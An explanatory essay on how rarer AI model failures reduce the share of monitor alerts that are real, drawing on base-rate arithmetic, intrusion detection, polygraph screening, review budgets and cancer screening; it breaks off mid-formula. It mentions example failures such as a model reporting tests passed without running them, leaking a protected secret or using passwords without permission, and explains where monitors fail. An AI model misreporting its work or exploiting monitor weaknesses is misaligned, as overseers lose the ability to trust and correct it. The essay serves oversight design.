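# How Falling Failure Rates in AI Models Make Alerts Less Useful

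## Base rates, error rates and the share of alerts that are real

AI models now carry out long tasks with little supervision, including writing and running software, searching files, sending messages and operating other programs. The companies that build and deploy them want to know when a model does something it should not. This can be minor, such as reporting that a test passed without running it, or serious, such as using a password without permission. A failure is any conduct by a model that its overseers want to catch.

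Nobody can read everything a widely used model does, so overseers rely on monitors. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads the record of a session (one complete run of a model on a task) and scores it for signs of failure. When the score passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alert, and a person usually reviews the session.

Monitors miss some failures and flag some sessions in which nothing went wrong. As models fail less often, fewer alerts are real, but there are as many false alarms as before because the number of harmless sessions hasn't fallen. A reviewer who once found a real problem in half of all alerts may end up finding one in a hundred, or one in a thousand. Doctors who screen healthy people for rare diseases and people who watch computer networks for intruders have long had this difficulty. Overseers could respond by distrusting the alerts, or by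 accepting many false alarms because a missed failure might be a disaster. They could also add automatic checks before a person reviews an alert, or have people review randomly chosen sessions, whatever the monitor's score. The case for each response depends on the model's failure rate and the monitor's error rates.

### Counting the alerts

The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all sessions that contain a failure. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of failures that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. It often differs greatly from the share of alerts that are false, though the two are easily confused. The share of alerts that are real failures is the monitor's precision, called positive predictive value in medicine.

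Suppose a company runs one million sessions a week, and its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the base rate is 1%, 10,000 sessions contain a failure and 990,000 do not. The monitor flags 9,000 of the failures and 9,900 of the harmless sessions. Of these 18,900 alerts, 9,000 are real, so precision is about 48%.

Now let the model improve while the monitor stays exactly as it was.

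| Base rate | Sessions with a failure | Failures flagged | False alarms | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.09% |

Failures become a thousand times rarer from the top row to the bottom, but the number of alerts falls by less than half. Even if the model never failed, the monitor would flag 1% of the million harmless sessions each week, producing 10,000 alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewers spend about 21 minutes for every real failure they find at a base rate of 1%, and about 185 hours at 0.001%.

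For any monitor, precision is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and the total number of sessions cancels out:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of an alert given a failure (sensitivity) into the chance of a failure given an alert (precision). In the table, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay constant as the base rate falls, but in practice they may change. If the remaining failures are the subtler ones, sensitivity also falls, and precision is lower than the table shows.

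### The same rule in odds

The theorem is easier to use in odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Divide the real alerts by the false alarms, instead of by all alerts, and the formula becomes a single multiplication:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. For the monitor in the table it is 90% ÷ 1% = 90, whatever the base rate. An alert therefore raises odds of 1:99 to 90:99, which is close to even, but raises odds of 1:9,999 only to 90:9,999, which is still less than 1%. When failures are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so a tenfold fall in the base rate cuts precision almost tenfold.

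An alert with a precision of 0.9% is still informative. At a base rate of 0.01%, a session the monitor flags is nearly 900 times as likely to contain a failure as one it passes. The alert is strong evidence of a failure, but a failure was extremely unlikely beforehand, and people find it hard to keep both facts in mind.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel measured how hard people find it to use base rates. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), she described a hit-and-run accident involving a cab in a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. She asked people how likely it was that the cab was green. The odds before the testimony are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the odds afterwards are 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. The median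 and most common answer was 80%. People repeated the witness's accuracy and ignored the proportion of green cabs. Only about a tenth of them gave an answer near 41%.

Clinical psychologists were making this mistake with real patients, and the point was first worked out in practical terms for their tests. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to show the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave a fuller treatment in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its precision. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson later applied the argument to detecting computer break-ins.

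In a 1955 address to psychologists, published as *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956), Paul Meehl explained that a positive result is more likely right than wrong only if the odds of the condition in the population exceed the false-alarm rate divided by the sensitivity. One of his examples is a test that detects 80% of patients with brain damage and wrongly flags 15% of the others, when one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, the test flags 80 with brain damage and 135 without, so a positive result is wrong more often than right. Meehl also knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without a suicide. He argued that unless the clinic's suicide indicators were close to infallible, the skilled time spent scoring them was of doubtful value.

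Under Meehl's condition, the monitor in the table breaks even at odds of 1 to 90, a base rate of about 1.1%. Below that rate, most of its alerts are false.

### What it takes to keep precision steady

The odds formula also gives the false-alarm rate a monitor needs for a given share of its alerts to be real. Suppose the overseers want half of all alerts to be real, and sensitivity stays at 90%. At a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.9%. At 0.1% the limit is about 0.09%, and at 0.001% it is about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million harmless sessions. Each time the model's failure rate falls tenfold, the monitor's false-alarm rate must also fall about tenfold to keep the same share of alerts real.

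Raising sensitivity can improve precision much less than lowering the false-alarm rate can. At a base rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that caught every failure would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. That is the largest gain possible from sensitivity, which cannot go above 100%, while the false-alarm rate can in principle keep falling.

The quickest way to lower the false-alarm rate is to raise the threshold, which loses some sensitivity. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Moving the cutting score from 90 to 100 lowered the false-alarm rate from 32% to about 20%. Precision rose from 72% to 80% where 45% of the people tested had the condition, and from 38% to 50% where 16% had it. Sensitivity was 100% at the lower cut and fell only to 97% in the group with the higher base rate.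 How much sensitivity an AI monitor would lose for a similar gain in precision depends on how well its scores separate failures from harmless sessions. Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

A revised test can detect more true cases and still make more errors overall. In another of Meehl's examples, a revised index detects an additional 20% of people with schizophrenia and wrongly flags an additional 5% of everyone else. In a clinic where one patient in ten has schizophrenia, that means 20 more correct detections and 45 more false ones per 1,000 patients, so the total number of wrong diagnoses rises by 25.

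### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Several common measures of a monitor's performance do not reflect this effect. Accuracy, for example, is the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.001%, the accuracy of the monitor in the table rises slightly, from 98.9% to 99.0%, while its precision falls from 48% to 0.09%. A program that never raised an alert would be more accurate than the monitor at both base rates, with 99% at the higher and 99.999% at the lower. Meehl gave a similar example, in which one patient in ten is psychotic and a sign identifies 85% of psychotic patients but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Relying on the sign produces 150 errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 100 from classifying every patient as not psychotic.

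Researchers who compare monitors often prefer the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They draw it by moving the threshold from strict to lax and plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each step. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random guessing. Sensitivity is measured only on failures and the false-alarm rate only on harmless sessions, so the curve looks the same whether failures are half of all sessions or one in a million.

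A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, does change with the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compared the two kinds of curve on simulated data, first with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases and then with 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves did not change. At one point on them, a classifier found 500 positives with 160 false alarms in the first dataset and 500 positives with 1,600 false alarms in the second, so its precision fell from about three quarters to about a quarter.

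Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same thing in real data, with programs that search a genome for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. One test set held 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, a base rate of 0.8%. The program with the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054, and a different program ranked first on the precision-recall curve. Yet when they reviewed 33 published studies with similarly lopsided data, they found that 22 used ROC curves and 4 used precision-recall curves.

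Scale is part of the problem with ROC curves. When failures are rare, only false-alarm rates below 1% matter, and on a plot ten centimetres wide, these all lie within a millimetre of the left edge.

A precision-recall curve depends on the base rate of the data used to draw it. A monitor that flags sessions at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so this baseline is 50% in a test set where half the sessions contain a failure and 0.1% in a deployment where one in a thousand does. Test sets for AI monitors are often half failures because researchers want to study failures. Precision measured on these sets is a poor guide to precision in deployment until someone recalculates it for the deployment base rate.

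*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI monitors can predict, from the innocuous early steps of an AI agent's task, whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical versions of the same task, and the paper then recalculates precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, which would have a precision of only 44% at that base rate. Precision for the seven models listed ranged from 35% to 100%. None of them met the paper's fairly lenient standard of missing no more than a quarter of the unethical cases with a precision of at least 70%.

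Both ends of that range look worse at lower base rates. Google's Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the unethical cases with a precision of 35%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Those rates give a precision of about 86% on a half-and-half test set, but 0.6% at a base rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms, though it missed 31% of the unethical cases. But a monitor that raises no false alarms on 500 harmless cases could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false if the base rate were 0.1%. Testers need a very large number of harmless sessions to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough for rare failures, and most benchmarks are far too small.

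### What counts as one case

The base rate of failure depends on the unit counted, even when the model's behavior stays the same. In the second row of the table, one session in a thousand contains a failure. If each session consists of 50 actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and each failure is a single bad action, the base rate per action is 1 in 50,000. If each user runs 20 sessions a week and failures are spread randomly across users, the weekly base rate per user, meaning the share who encounter at least one failure, is about 2%. That share is lower if failures cluster among a few users with unusual tasks.

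The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit, and combining it with a failure rate measured in a different unit gives the wrong precision. If the table's 1% false-alarm rate applied to each action instead of each session, the monitor would wrongly flag about 40% of harmless 50-action sessions, assuming its errors are independent. With sensitivity at 90% of failures, precision per session would be about 0.2% instead of 8.3%. To match the table, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per action.

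*PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that its 8% figure has a similar weakness. The figure comes from studies of how often users send malicious queries, used as the closest available stand-in for how often a model misbehaves. The rate at which a model misbehaves unasked is a different quantity and could easily be a hundred times smaller. If it were, the precision of the detector in the paper's example would fall from 44% to about 0.7%.

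## The case that alerts stop being useful when failures are rare

Some people conclude from this arithmetic that overseers should stop relying on alerts once failures are rare enough. A reviewer who must read a thousand false alarms to find one failure will probably stop reading them carefully and miss the failure. People who defend computer networks reached the same conclusion before AI monitors existed.

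### How few false alarms a small network can afford

An intrusion detection system is a program that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated how low such a system's false-alarm rate must be for most of its alarms to be real.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its computers write about 1,000,000 log records and intruders attempt perhaps two break-ins. From an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave, he estimated that each one affects about ten records. So 20 records in every million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. One security officer, who also has other duties, deals with all the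 alarms.

Suppose the system never misses an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms and 2 real ones a day, so about 2% of its alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. Even if it detects only 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, about 58% of its alarms are real at this lower false-alarm rate. He concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

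Axelsson advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds strict because people compare it with the number of harmless events instead. By Axelsson's standard, the monitor in the earlier tables would be hopeless at his site, because its 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day for at most two real ones.

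Axelsson also doubted that operators would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. No experiments had tested security officers, but research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would be extremely sceptical of every alarm at that rate. Intruders can take advantage of this scepticism. He cites a US Marine Corps sabotage manual from the 1940s, which advises getting past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

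The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the requirement with published tests of real systems. Several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best results came close to the requirement, but one of these came from a simulated network, where detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. Axelsson left open whether any system could meet the requirement in normal use.

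His figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on an assumed rate of two intrusions a day and on each intrusion affecting only ten records. Someone who uses a stolen account for a week leaves far more traces, so the system has many chances to detect the intrusion. Similarly, an AI model that misbehaves throughout a long session creates more chances for detection than one that takes a single bad action.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

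*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of the evidence on lie-detector tests, gives an example of how many real cases a higher threshold can miss. The Department of Energy was using the tests to screen staff at its laboratories. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

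| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to look into about 200 people for each spy they found. With the second, they would look into about 20 for each one they found, but eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs and access to secrets.

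The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees in federal agencies. It accepted that the test might deter some spies or prompt some confessions, because people believe it works. If agencies did use it, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors also screen for disease with imperfect tests, but seldom when the disease is very rare. When they do, they either use a far more accurate test or follow the first test with a better one. No such follow-up existed for the polygraph.

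The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An AI company could make the same mistake. If its managers believe that a monitor is checking every session, they may put less effort into other safeguards, even though the reviewers have stopped reading most of the alerts. The company would then be less protected than if it had no monitor.

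The company has one large advantage over the security agency. A reviewer who opens a flagged session can often see what the model did, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of work and does not put a loyal employee under suspicion. The case against alerts from AI monitors therefore depends mostly on how much time reviewers spend on false alarms.

### The work behind each failure found

The earlier example had a million sessions a week, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert and works 40 hours a week.

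| Base rate | Alerts a week | Full-time reviewers | Failures found | Failures found per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,900 | 118 | 9,000 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 10,890 | 68 | 900 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 10,089 | 63 | 90 | 1.4 |
| 0.001% | 10,009 | 63 | 9 | 0.14 |

At a base rate of 0.001%, the company needs about 63 full-time reviewers to find nine failures a week. Each reviewer finds one failure about every seven weeks, after 278 hours of reading. The first tenfold improvement in the model accounts for most of the reduction in reviewers, and the last accounts for almost none. Fifteen minutes may also be too little time to review a session in which a model worked for several hours. At an hour per alert, the company would need 250 reviewers.

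Few companies would hire that many people for nine failures. Suppose this one has ten reviewers, who can read 1,600 alerts a week, or 16% of the total. If they pick alerts at random, they will find between one and two of the week's ten failures on average. The monitor still has a sensitivity of 90%, but the monitor and reviewers together catch only about 14% of failures, because most of the alerts go unread.

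The company could instead raise the threshold until the monitor produces only 1,600 alerts, a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%. Researchers who study AI monitors often start from a limit of this kind. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assumes that a company can handle only a fixed number of false alarms, set at 10% of harmless transcripts, and looks for the monitor that catches the most misuse within that limit. The 10% limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, but it would be far too loose for the company in the example, which would get 100,000 false alarms a week and need about 625 people to read them.

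Reviewers who get more alerts than they can handle may stop using them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers of public health data who faced thousands of alerts a day and went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They also could not tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or a badly calibrated system.

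### More traffic and more checks

A better model may also attract more use, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the base rate falls from 0.01% to 0.001% while traffic grows from one million to ten million sessions a week. There are still 100 failures a week, and the monitor still flags 90 of them, but false alarms rise from about 10,000 to about 100,000. The company now needs about 625 reviewers instead of 63, so each failure takes ten times as much work to find. Axelsson expected something similar in network security. He thought faster computers would write more log records, and he doubted that break-ins would increase at the same rate.

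As the earlier example of 50-action sessions showed, false alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same session many times. Some monitors score every action, so that someone can intervene before the model does any damage. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm is

share flagged = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per action)^(number of actions)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, the monitor flags about 1% of harmless sessions with 10 actions, 9.5% of those with 100 actions and 63% of those with 1,000. A monitor that works well on short tasks can therefore become unusable as models take on longer ones, even if the monitor and the model's behaviour stay the same.

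In practice the errors are not independent, because an unusual but harmless session may set off the monitor several times. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Raghav gave an AI agent a secret to protect, such as an access token, and had a second agent press for it over up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's steps, a small classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether the agent was about to reveal the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of the steps in control runs, in which the second agent never asked for the secret.

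The runs in which the agent was pressed but never gave in had a median of 23 steps. If the classifier's errors had been independent, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one flag. The errors were clustered, so the actual figure was 59%, but stopping the agent at every flag would still have interrupted most of the harmless runs. Raghav then tightened the threshold until only about one harmless run in twenty had a flag. At that threshold, the classifier gave a warning in 10 of the 38 runs with a leak, whereas at the looser threshold it had flagged the leaking step itself in 31.

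Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, studied how false alarms from drift detectors accumulate over days. These programs compare the data now reaching a machine-learning system with older reference data and raise an alarm if the two differ. Singh ran five of them once a day for 30 simulated days on census data about income. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, a detector common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it received 50 records a day. It did so on 29 days with 100 records, about 12 with 150, and fewer than 2 with 200. With larger batches it raised almost none.

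This shows that a widely used detector with a standard threshold can give a false alarm nearly every day. It is weaker evidence that small error rates add up over repeated checks. The population stability index failed because small batches vary a lot by chance, and larger batches fixed the problem. Three of the other detectors are statistical tests with a nominal error rate of 5%, which would produce one or two false alarms in 30 daily checks, but they averaged fewer than one. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, greatly reduced the false alarms. However, his detailed results are the same with and without it.

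His results do show that a low false-alarm rate can be misleading. One of the three tests hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it also missed every change that Singh introduced into the data. Another had about as few false alarms and detected the largest change on 90% of days, so some detectors can be sensitive without raising many false alarms.

### Is the monitor any less informative?

Defenders of alerts reply that the monitor is as informative as before, because an alert still multiplies the odds of a failure by 90. When 0.001% of sessions contain a failure, people reading sessions at random would need about 25,000 hours to find one, while people reading only the sessions that triggered alerts would need 278. Precision has fallen because the model has improved, they argue, and it would be strange to discard a tool that makes the search 90 times faster just because there are fewer failures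 to find.

This is right about the evidence, but the reviewer has to act on the resulting probability. After an alert, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 1,100, and no company would suspend a customer or withdraw a model on those odds. A 90-fold gain over random reading also doesn't show that reading the alerts is worth the time, because the same 63 people could spend their week fixing failures the company already knows about or improving the monitor.

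Operators can choose a response between acting on every alert and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on network security, accepts that acting on every signal is too expensive when hackers are rare, but says that ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes rules that base the response to a signal on a waiting time. For AI agents, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using a monitor's scores to decide which sessions people should read first. Their detector looks for agents that quietly leave a task unfinished. In a test set where 87% of runs had failed, about 98% of its alerts were real. They calculated that if 1% of runs failed and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only 6% of alerts would be real. Halving the false-alarm rate would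 raise that to only 10%.

Reading the highest-scoring sessions first helps only if real failures tend to score higher than false alarms, which may not be true among sessions that have already passed the threshold. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined four combinations of monitor and dataset, in which between 39% and 58% of alarms came from safe runs. Real and false alarms often had similar scores, so sorting by score left them mixed together. A team with time to read only 1,600 of 10,000 alerts might do little better by reading the highest-scoring alerts first than by choosing at random.

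When failures are very rare, an alert is enough reason to investigate, but not to take drastic action without investigating first. Whether an investigation is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. Taking 278 hours to catch a model that lied about running a test is hard to justify, but the same effort would be worthwhile if it caught a model copying customers' passwords.

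## The case for tolerating false alarms when a miss is costly

Even if every figure in the case against alerts is correct, reviewers may still have good reason to keep reading alerts. If a missed failure might lose a company its customers, the company could sensibly put up with thousands of false alarms to avoid one miss. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet makes the same point about the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, preventing one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms.

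### The break-even probability

A review costs the same whatever the reviewer finds, and it averts a loss only if the session contains a failure. The expected gain from a review is therefore the probability of a failure times the loss averted, minus the cost of the review. That gain is positive when

probability of failure > cost of review ÷ loss averted

Catching a failure often prevents less damage than the failure causes. If a model has already emailed a customer's records to a stranger, a review may stop it from happening again but cannot get the records back.

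In the running example, at a base rate of 0.001%, the monitor raises 10,009 alerts a week and nine are real, a precision of 0.09%. Suppose a 15-minute review costs $20 and catching a failure averts a loss of $100,000. Reviewing then breaks even at a precision of 0.02%, and the monitor's precision is more than four times that. Reviewing every alert costs about $200,000 a week and averts $900,000 of losses. If catching a failure averts only $5,000, break-even precision is 0.4%, and the same $200,000 of reviewing averts $45,000. Reviewing every alert saves more than it costs once the loss averted per failure exceeds about $22,000.

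The length of a review matters just as much. If each review takes an hour and costs $80, the break-even precision for a $100,000 loss rises to 0.08%, and the alerts save barely more than they cost.

Meehl's condition, that a positive result should be more likely right than wrong, applies only when a false alarm and a miss do equal harm, which would be a strange assumption for most AI failures.

### Why the best threshold rises as failures get rarer

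Signal detection theory, which deals with telling a signal from noise, puts the same rule in terms of the monitor's score. Each score has its own likelihood ratio (how much more common it is among failures than among harmless sessions), and a session is worth reviewing when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × cost ratio

The cost ratio is the cost of reviewing a harmless session divided by the net gain from reviewing a failure. If a review costs $20 and catching a failure prevents a $100,000 loss, the ratio is 20 ÷ 99,980, or about 0.0002. The other factor is the odds against a failure, which grow about tenfold each time the base rate falls tenfold.

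| Base rate | Ratio needed if a review averts $100,000 | Ratio needed if it averts $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 40 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 402 |

Alerts from the example monitor have an average ratio of 90, and the sessions it passes have a ratio of about 0.1. At a base rate of 1% and a loss of $100,000, the company should read every session, because even one that the monitor passes carries an expected loss of about $100. At a base rate of 0.001%, it should read only sessions whose scores are at least 20 times as common among failures as among other sessions. People who tolerate false alarms because misses are costly should therefore tolerate fewer as the model improves, and accept missing a larger share of the remaining failures.

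### The last alert worth reading

The figure of 0.09% is an average over all the alerts, and an average can hide a large number of worthless reviews. A company choosing a threshold needs to know the precision of the alerts just above it, since those are the ones that a slightly higher threshold would remove. Here is one way the 10,009 alerts might divide up by score, with invented numbers:

| Score | Alerts | Real failures, on average | Precision | Loss averted per review at $100,000 | Loss averted per review at $5,000 |
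|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% | $700 | $35 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 1.8 | 0.06% | $60 | $3 |
| Low | 6,009 | 0.2 | 0.003% | $3 | $0.17 |

If a miss costs $100,000, reading the alerts saves more than it costs on average, but the company spends about $120,000 a week on the low-scoring ones to avert $20,000 of losses. It would do better to raise the threshold and drop them. If a miss costs $5,000, reading all the alerts costs more than it saves, but the 1,000 with the highest scores are still worth reading because each costs $20 to read and averts an expected loss of $35.

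The same table shows how the best threshold changes with the failure rate. If failures were ten times as common, the 6,000 low-scoring alerts would contain about two real failures a week instead of 0.2. At $100,000 per failure, reviewing them would avert an average of about $33 in losses per alert, enough to justify a $20 review. If the model then improved tenfold, those alerts would no longer be worth reviewing, even though the monitor had not changed.

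If real and false alarms have similar scores, as in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, precision is about the same in every score band, so the company must either read all the alerts or find another way to sort them.

### Ranking under a fixed budget

Most companies decide how many reviewers to employ before they work out a break-even probability. If the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy is to rank sessions by expected loss averted (the probability of failure times the loss a review would avert) and review them from the top until time runs out. The threshold is then the expected loss averted for the last session reviewed. If reviews differ in length, the company should rank sessions by expected loss averted per minute of review.

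Sorting sessions by expected loss can give a very different order from sorting them by the monitor's score. A session with a 2% chance of a failure that would cost $500 has an expected loss of $10. One with a 0.05% chance of a failure that would cost $1 million has an expected loss of $500, so reviewers should read it first, even though its chance of failure is 40 times lower. Sessions in which the model can move money or reach customer data should go near the top of the list even when their scores are modest.

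The ten reviewers in the earlier example could read 1,600 alerts a week. With the scores in the table and a loss of $100,000 per failure, they would read all the high-scoring alerts and 600 of the middle ones. They would find about seven of the week's ten failures, compared with one or two if they picked alerts at random. The last alert they read would avert an expected loss of $60 for $20 of work, which is a reason to hire more reviewers. If the base rate then fell evenly across all kinds of session, the alerts would stay in the same order, but reading each one would avert a smaller expected loss. Eventually the reviewers should stop before their time runs out, because the remaining alerts would each avert less than $20.

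### Two screening programmes

Cancer screening is a good test of this view because doctors have run large trials to measure the harm from false alarms and the benefit of early detection. Health services recommend mammography even though most of its alarms are false. Screening in England found 19,291 breast cancers in 2024–25, or nine for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). *Can mechanical imaging increase the specificity of mammography screening?* cites figures from three countries, where clinics called back between 3.2% of women (Norway) and 9.1% (the United States) for further tests. About 90% of those recalls were false alarms.

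The US Preventive Services Task Force still recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Its *Breast Cancer* (2024) cites computer models in which this schedule averts about eight deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening and produces 1,376 false positives, or about 170 for each death averted. Most of these false positives lead to more imaging and some anxiety. Among women who have a digital mammogram every two years for ten years, about 38% get at least one false positive, but only about 7% have a biopsy because of one.

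Screening also does harm when the alarm is correct. In the models' estimates, 14 women per 1,000 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have troubled them, and some have surgery or radiotherapy for it. A full account of a monitor's drawbacks should likewise include the time engineers spend on real but trivial failures.

Ovarian screening also seemed promising. Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016), in *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, reported on about 200,000 women aged 50 to 74. A quarter had a yearly blood test, followed by an ultrasound scan if the level of a protein called CA125 rose. Another quarter had a yearly scan, and half had no screening. In the blood-test group, surgeons found 212 cancers and operated on 488 women who did not have cancer, so about 30% of the operations found cancer. In the scan-only group, they found 164 cancers and performed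 1,634 needless operations, so about 9% found cancer.

The blood-test programme looks no worse than mammography on precision alone, but that comparison favours it because an operation comes later in the process than a recall. Earlier in the process, according to USPSTF's *Ovarian Cancer* (2018), 44% of the women without ovarian cancer in that group had at least one positive blood test after the first round of screening. An ovarian false alarm can also do far more harm than a mammogram recall, because doctors usually have to remove the whole ovary to check it for cancer. About 3% of the women who had a needless operation in the British trial had complications, and across the trials that the USPSTF reviewed, up to 15% had major ones.

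For several years, it seemed that screening might save lives, which could have justified its high costs. Jacobs and colleagues estimated 15% fewer deaths from ovarian cancer in the blood-test group after 11 years, though the uncertainty ranged from a 3% increase to a 30% reduction. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* found that this benefit did not make screening cost-effective over the first 11 years. When the study projected the benefit over a lifetime, the cost was £8,864 for each additional year of life in good health, which is cheap by the usual standards of British medicine. Both calculations included the same tests and needless operations during the trial, so the answer depended on deaths that screening had not yet prevented.

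After longer follow-up, Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, found that the blood test had increased diagnoses at the earliest stage by 47% and reduced those at the latest stage by 24.5%. But about 0.6% of women in every group, screened or not, had died of ovarian cancer. Menon and colleagues concluded that general screening could not be recommended. The USPSTF had already advised against it in 2018, based on three trials.

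The two programmes therefore differed mainly in how much loss they averted. Mammography tends to find cancers while treatment can still change the outcome, and the ovarian tests did not do this often enough. If a review averts no loss, the break-even formula has no solution, and even a monitor with perfect precision would not be worth using. An AI company could repeat the mistake made with ovarian screening if it counts only the failures its reviewers find. It should also count how many they find in time to prevent the damage.

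### Decision curves

Doctors rarely have an agreed figure for the harm of a missed cancer. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to compare tests without one. They start from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would want to act. It reflects how that person weighs missing a disease against acting unnecessarily. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold probability is then 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

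The method then counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after scaling the false positives down by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ all cases) − (false positives ÷ all cases) × (threshold probability ÷ (1 − threshold probability))

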